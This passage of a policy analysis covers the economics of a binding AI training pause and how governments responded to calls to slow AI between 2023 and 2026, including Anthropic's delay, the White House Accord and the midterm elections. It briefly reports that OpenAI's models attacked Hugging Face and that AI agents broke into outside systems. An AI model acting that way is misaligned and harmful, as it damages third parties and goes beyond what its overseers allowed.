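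Anthropic's new shares were volatile, falling by more than 10 per cent on the second day, by which time the offering had raised $119.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). Reuters judged in *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) that the offering had failed to revive enthusiasm for AI companies in general.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic might wait longer if its safety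 and security were still not good enough in January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, where dozens had already moved.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). By 4 December they were about 45 per cent above the offer price, according to Fortune. Readers of the prospectus already knew about a delay of more than a month. Over the weekend before the opening rise, there had been rumours, which Anthropic did not confirm, that it had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Investors may have bought the shares because they thought the company was further ahead than they had realised, so the gains do not show that investors like delays.

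One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested a less flattering explanation for the delay. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought this was unlikely because of the risk of whistleblowers. Even if the delay was real, investors had little reason to sell, because Anthropic could still offer its existing models and expected to resume training within weeks.

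### How a binding pause could cause a winter

A binding pause would stop every frontier company at once, perhaps for years. The danger to investment comes from payments the companies have already promised. A developer borrows to build a data centre and repays the loan from the rent. The tenant, usually a large technology company or an AI company, pays the rent from its sales or with money from investors. If an AI company can no longer raise money, it may default on its rent. The developer then cannot repay its lenders, other lenders become reluctant to finance new data centres, and chipmakers lose orders.

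OpenAI looks vulnerable to this. Its revenue and operating loss imply that it spent about $19 billion in the second quarter, almost three times its revenue. It would spend less on training during a pause, but if sales did not grow, it would have to cut total costs by about 65 per cent to break even. Otherwise it would need more money from investors who no longer knew when its next product would arrive.

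On the other hand, revenue from existing models might grow for a while. Siddiqui reported that in September OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription because it lacked the computing power. A halt in training would free a lot of computing power to serve such customers. But competition might drive prices down if no company could offer a better model than its rivals.

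A rough example shows how much depends on the timing of the payments. Suppose that all governments enforce a two-year halt to training frontier models, while companies continue to sell the models they have. The example assumes that:

- Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle must pay the full $3 trillion in equal yearly amounts, and they sign no new contracts.
- OpenAI's revenue stays at its second-quarter rate, which is about $27 billion a year, and Anthropic's stays at $65 billion, the annual rate it had passed by the end of July.
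- All $92 billion of this revenue goes towards the $3 trillion, leaving nothing for staff or other costs. AI revenue at other companies is left out.
- Without a pause, capital spending would have stayed at the $740 billion that four of the five companies planned for 2026.

| | Payments spread over 15 years | Payments spread over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Due each year | $200 billion | $600 billion |
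| Share covered by OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | 46% | 15% |
| Remainder, to come from other business or borrowing | $108 billion | $508 billion |
| Fall in yearly spending compared with 2026 | $540 billion | $140 billion |

If the payments are spread over 15 years, the five companies could probably afford them, but their suppliers would lose almost three-quarters of their orders. If the payments fall due within five years, the suppliers would keep most of their orders for a while, but the five companies would have to find about half a trillion dollars a year from advertising, cloud computing, other sales or loans. The real contracts combine short and long schedules, because companies pay for equipment soon after ordering it and for leases over decades. Doubling the revenue to $184 billion would cover 92 per cent of the payments on the 15-year schedule but only 31 per cent on the five-year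 one.

The last row is especially rough, because the $3 trillion includes electricity and some spending unrelated to AI, while the $740 billion leaves out Oracle. Even so, investment falls sharply in the slower case, without any defaults and with customers still buying AI products.

A six-month pause would be much less damaging. Companies could meet a few months' payments from their savings, and lenders would have less reason to refuse new loans if they knew when training would resume. Lenders would find an unclear end date harder to accept, as did the biotechnology companies that avoided Somerville in the early 1980s.

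### A burst bubble or a profitable rest

Leicht expects a ban on new data centres to crash the AI market, while Luria thinks that some of the largest companies would profit from building fewer of them. Both could be right, because they are describing different companies. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have large businesses that don't depend on the next AI model. According to The Next Web, Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than they generated in 2026, so they would benefit quickly from building less. Nvidia, OpenAI and companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips, have far less other business to rely on.

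Luria's argument is weaker evidence against an AI winter than it first seems. He predicted that the big technology companies would "all stop building data centers and just digest what they have". This would be good for their shareholders, but AI investment would still collapse. Interest in AI might survive, however, since customers would keep using the models and companies would keep earning money from them.

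The signed contracts also limit how quickly companies could stop adding capacity. Luria assumed that they could simply stop, but they may have to pay for data centres they no longer want. They would probably try to delay deliveries, sublet buildings or renegotiate leases, and each concession they won would be a loss for a supplier, a landlord or a lender.

If AI companies' share prices are a bubble that future profits could never justify, a pause would bring forward losses that investors would have suffered anyway. People whose pensions had shrunk might then blame those who asked for the pause, and nobody could prove to them that the crash would have happened without it. If the prices are reasonable, investors would have more reason to wait, because a pause would only delay the profits.

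A pause in the United States alone might send AI investment to China, much as Europe's halt sent plant biotechnology research to the Americas. Total investment might then fall only a little, but safety advocates would probably consider this worse than an AI winter.

### Why a call to slow down is weak evidence

When a call for a slowdown lowers a share price, the fall is roughly the increase in the probability of a halt multiplied by the loss investors expect from one. Suppose that Nvidia's 3.4 per cent fall on 14 September was entirely due to Amodei's essay. If the essay raised the probability of a binding halt by 5 percentage points, investors expected such a halt to destroy about two-thirds of Nvidia's value. If it raised the probability by 20 points, they expected a loss of only 17 per cent. Nobody knows which is closer, so the fall doesn't show whether investors expected a halt to cause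 a crash or a mild loss.

Luria thought that nothing had really slowed down. He said the companies had not announced a moratorium on training, and each would keep racing until they all did. In November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", although they also proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people.

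Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios in August that the length and strength of voluntary slowdowns would depend partly on market pressure. Anthropic's executives could delay training and then resume if their share price did not recover, a choice they would not have under a legal ban. In September investors had little reason to expect a ban, since President Trump had dismissed the companies' warnings as a hoax.

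## How governments responded to calls to slow AI, 2023 to 2026

Prominent people asked governments to slow AI down in the open letter of March 2023 and again in the company leaders' appeals of September 2026. Both times, governments quickly issued declarations. Binding rules took longer, and the United States dropped its first set after less than fifteen months. No government has yet imposed a general pause on AI development, so these responses can't show what officials would do during one.

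### The first wave

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, counts 28 signatories to the Bletchley Declaration, which focused on safety and fair access to AI. The United States and China both signed. The signatories agreed that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm and that governments should study the risks together, but they took on no specific duties.

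President Biden had gone further two days before the summit, with an executive order on 30 October 2023. The order used a Korean War law on industrial production to make companies report any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations and share the results of their safety tests. Training GPT-4 had probably taken well under half that many calculations, so the order mainly prepared officials for later models. It gave them information but no power to stop a training run. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

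The European Union passed the most comprehensive law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers who break these rules and, as a last resort, require them to withdraw a model from the European market. The Act does not limit how quickly companies may train new models.

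In 2024, a bipartisan US Senate group published a report recommending that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it, but little followed, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

### How much the letter caused

Most of these measures had other origins. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the letter. Britain announced a taskforce on large AI models earlier in March 2023, and the taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute. By then, ChatGPT had already drawn the attention of ministers in many countries to AI. In May 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Any of these events could have persuaded a government to act.

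The letter's influence is easiest to see in the European Parliament. In April 2023, twelve members working on the AI Act replied to it publicly. They disagreed with its more alarming passages but shared some of its concerns, promised rules for powerful general-purpose models and asked for a global summit. The final Act contained such rules, and the British summit took place seven months after the reply. The letter therefore probably sped up some decisions and drew attention to frontier models in particular.

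Governments also took up several tasks that the signatories had wanted to complete during the six-month halt, such as tracking large training runs and arranging for outsiders to test models, although the halt never happened. This is some evidence that asking for a pause can help produce weaker measures, contrary to the prediction that it would discredit them. However, many of the officials involved had wanted those measures anyway.

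### From safety to competition

President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The requirement to report large training runs ended with the order because Congress had never written that requirement into law. Six months later, the administration published a plan to speed up AI innovation and reduce federal scrutiny, as Garekar recounts.

Other governments also changed their emphasis. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and used it to announce large investments. Vice President JD Vance told delegates in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. At the next summit, in New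 Delhi in February 2026, governments endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures". MeriTalk notes that this wording fitted the Trump administration's position.

The EU delayed part of its AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules on high-risk uses, which were due to apply in August 2026. They would instead apply as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. The duties on developers of general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025, so the delay mattered more to companies selling recruitment software, for example, than to those training frontier models.

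### The fight over state laws

With no federal AI safety law, American states began to write their own. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut those models down, and made the developers liable for catastrophic harm in some cases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after AI companies and investors campaigned against it. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower law. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York passed a similar law that December.

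California's experience is a small test of the prediction that ambitious demands ruin the chances of modest ones. The stronger bill met fierce opposition and was vetoed, but legislators passed a weaker version within a year. The vetoed bill was not a pause, but its opponents made much the same arguments about lost innovation as opponents of a pause do.

The industry's allies in Washington tried to block state regulation of AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This became known as the "AI moratorium", although it would have paused regulation, not AI. Senators rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money, and two Republicans negotiated a five-year version, but the compromise failed. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did child-safety campaigners. On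 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

Supporters tried again in late 2025 but failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill. In December, Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so states could keep their laws unless a court or Congress overruled them.

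The Senate vote shows that few politicians would openly defend a ban on all state AI regulation with nothing to replace it. It is weaker evidence of support for safety rules, because the coalition against the ban included people who cared mainly about protecting children, musicians' copyright or states' rights.

### Trump, Sacks and Congress in September 2026

When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump rejected the idea within two days. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he told reporters, but he blamed "negative forces" for warning of dangers that he said would never arise. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, points out that the companies he was rebuffing build most of the frontier models the United States hopes to use to beat China. The next day Trump called the warnings a hoax in a phone call with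 Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference. He also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart" president.

David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to keep out competitors. He wrote that a company frightened of its own unreleased models could slow down by itself and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected that the companies feared lawsuits if their products helped someone carry out a damaging cyberattack.

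Sacks was right that a company can stop its own training, as OpenAI had done for two weeks that summer, but Amodei wanted rivals to slow down together. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, so he had asked the government for a waiver. Whether the charge of regulatory capture is fair depends on how legislators write the rules. California's law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most newcomers are exempt from those duties. The fear of lawsuits may well be real, but a company's warning can be true even if the company has a selfish reason for giving it.

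Congress did very little before the election. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to the White House, according to ABC News. Democrats held private meetings on AI, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Members of both parties agreed that the country needed more safeguards, yet even narrow bills had failed, including a bipartisan one on children's safety online. Senator Mark Warner, the Democrat who had repudiated the data-centre bill, said Congress never acted "until we have a holy heck moment". Its record supports him, since it moved quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, when the damage was already visible.

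The administration had some power over AI companies. In June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Trump also signed an order that month on government reviews of new models, but the reviews were voluntary.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, little more than two weeks after dismissing the warnings, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training frontier models should set up:

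1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should also stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

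The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, but a voluntary accord can't give them the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. None of the four layers requires a company to train its models more slowly.

The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. It will have helped officials catch up if they use it as a draft for such a law, but if they treat it as a substitute, it will confirm Holden Karnofsky's fear that governments might settle for voluntary promises.

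### The incident channel with China

In New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The Americans kept their chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. Their summit ended "without a formal AI agreement" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both governments then announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

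Bessent set out what he expected from the dialogue on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping them under human control. China's public summary did not list either subject. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

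A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or how the other side should respond to an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that without shared criteria, one government might still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

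Cold War history suggests why a hotline may still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the treaty that ended their atmospheric nuclear tests. Both agreements came from the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, though the treaty rested on five years of negotiation and was not a product of the hotline. American and Chinese officials have not yet begun comparable negotiations on limits to AI.

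### Burnham's proposal

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further than Trump in describing the danger. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, in ways nobody could fully understand or be sure of controlling. Britain's AI Security Institute had advised him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody could reliably show they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Hackers, probably using AI, had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions the week before.

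Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in; developers should tell governments and the public about risks and incidents; independent experts should check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve the public good and be kept away from criminals. None of these aims would pause training, although a government that took the first seriously might have to prohibit some models.

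For now the compact is not binding. Burnham asked AI companies to be open and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models, but he did not announce any power to require either. He made firmer decisions on matters that depend only on his own government. He created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the institute is to publish proposed international standards. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The government also plans to pass a law requiring essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, but it would cover the victims of attacks rather than AI developers.

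The G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, suspects that the prime minister's timetable could change dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. A year is also a long time in the AI industry, and Amodei's September warning about AI agents covered only the following six to twelve months.

### Campaign money

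The most organised opposition to AI regulation came from investors and executives. They worked mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its backers argue that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and they want a single federal law to replace state rules. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

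AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November. Groups that wanted stronger safety rules or opposed the power of technology companies spent $44.4 million of this, and pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million. The three largest gifts to Leading the Future, a pro-industry network, total $75 million, so it had either kept much of its money for later or spent it in ways this count leaves out.

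The industry's money seems to have achieved little. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises an argument by Casey Newton of Platformer that pro-AI super PACs got almost nothing for their spending, and neither did Elon Musk, who spent nearly half a billion dollars on the elections. All eleven candidates targeted by two of the opposing groups lost. But it was such a bad year for Republicans that a group opposing the party's vulnerable candidates could have had a perfect record without changing any votes.

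This spending is the closest thing so far to an organised backlash against restrictions on AI. It came from people with a financial interest in the technology, as supporters of a pause would expect, and it began before anyone had imposed one. A pause would threaten much larger sums, so the industry might then spend far more than $27.9 million.

### The November election

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. Gage counted 40 of the 41 results as going against the industry. Texans elected Gina Hinojosa governor after she promised an immediate moratorium on new data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated a sitting senator he had called "the face of data centers".

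Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victory. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) argues that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victory at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Newton thinks that voters were angry mainly about prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, but that resentment of Trump's alliance with technology companies was also powerful.

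In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This shows that people cared about AI, but not that they would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue. Voters can call many issues major, and those who named AI may already have supported the Democrats. Hashim's more cautious reading of the national result is therefore safer than the view that AI mattered.

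The local measures are clearer evidence because voters were deciding directly on data centres. But these votes were held only where someone had put the question on the ballot, often in response to a proposal to build one. They show a strong backlash against data centres in those communities, which may have little to do with fear of losing control of AI. Anton Leicht's warning that other causes would shape any popular movement against AI applies here.

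These votes could still slow AI more than anything national governments did that autumn. Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoria that might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity, according to Hashim. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports, however, that analysts still expected strong capital spending on AI in 2027. Both forecasts could prove right if companies moved their projects. Newton objects to data-centre bans in general because companies can build in other states or countries.

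Franzen (2026) explains in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that from January 2027 the Democrats can investigate companies, negotiate over spending and block Trump's nominees. Legislation will be harder because Trump can veto bills. The morning after the vote, Hashim thought the party might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 and 290, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Supporters of stem cell research also had majorities in Congress, but President Bush's vetoes blocked them until he left office. Hashim still expects Congress to pass a bill on frontier models in early 2027 and thinks Trump might even sign it. Newton, by contrast, notes that years of debate about social media after 2016 never produced meaningful regulation from Congress.

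### Statements, laws and budgets

This table separates what each measure requires from what its supporters hope it will lead to.

| Measure | Who has to do what | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No specific duties | Later summits put less emphasis on safety |
| US executive order, 2023 | Developers had to report very large training runs and safety tests | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
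| EU AI Act, 2024 | Developers of the most capable models must reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | These duties began in August 2025 |
| California law, 2025 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report critical incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York law, 2025 | Similar to California's | Due to take effect in 2027 |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies promise controls and audits, with no legal penalty | Signed in September 2026 |
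| US–China incident channel, 2026 | No published duty to report anything | Staffing and thresholds unknown in mid-November |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing yet | Britain hopes for agreement in 2027 |

Three of the eight responses listed are laws that bind AI developers, and none of the three is a US federal law. The European Commission has the strongest power, because it can remove a dangerous model from the EU market. No government on the list has a standing power to order all frontier developers to stop training at once.

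Governments have also gained expertise, though the budgets are modest. Britain gave its original taskforce £100 million in 2023, and some of the £700 million announced since then will go towards testing models. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. The European Commission planned for more than 140 staff in the office that enforces its rules on general-purpose models. These figures are hard to compare because the British money also covers cyber defence and the European staff have other duties. Even the full £700 million is about a thousandth of what four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

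Governments have therefore caught up, but only partly. The institutes outlasted the enthusiasm that created them, and Burnham had experts to consult when he became alarmed in 2026. Anthony Downs had observed the same persistence in earlier agencies. Biden's reporting rule did not survive, because it depended on one president's order. The American rules on gain-of-function research had the same weakness.

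The record also weakens one assumption behind the prediction of disengagement, that startling new models keep officials working on the problem. Companies released much more capable models throughout 2025 and early 2026, yet during that time the United States dropped its main safety rule and governments at the summits talked more about innovation. Officials returned to the subject after AI agents broke into outside systems and company leaders asked for a slowdown. This does not show that officials would stay engaged during a pause, when fewer incidents might occur. But attention has not been steady without a pause, at least in Washington, where a new president's strong dislike of regulation mattered more than the pace of AI.
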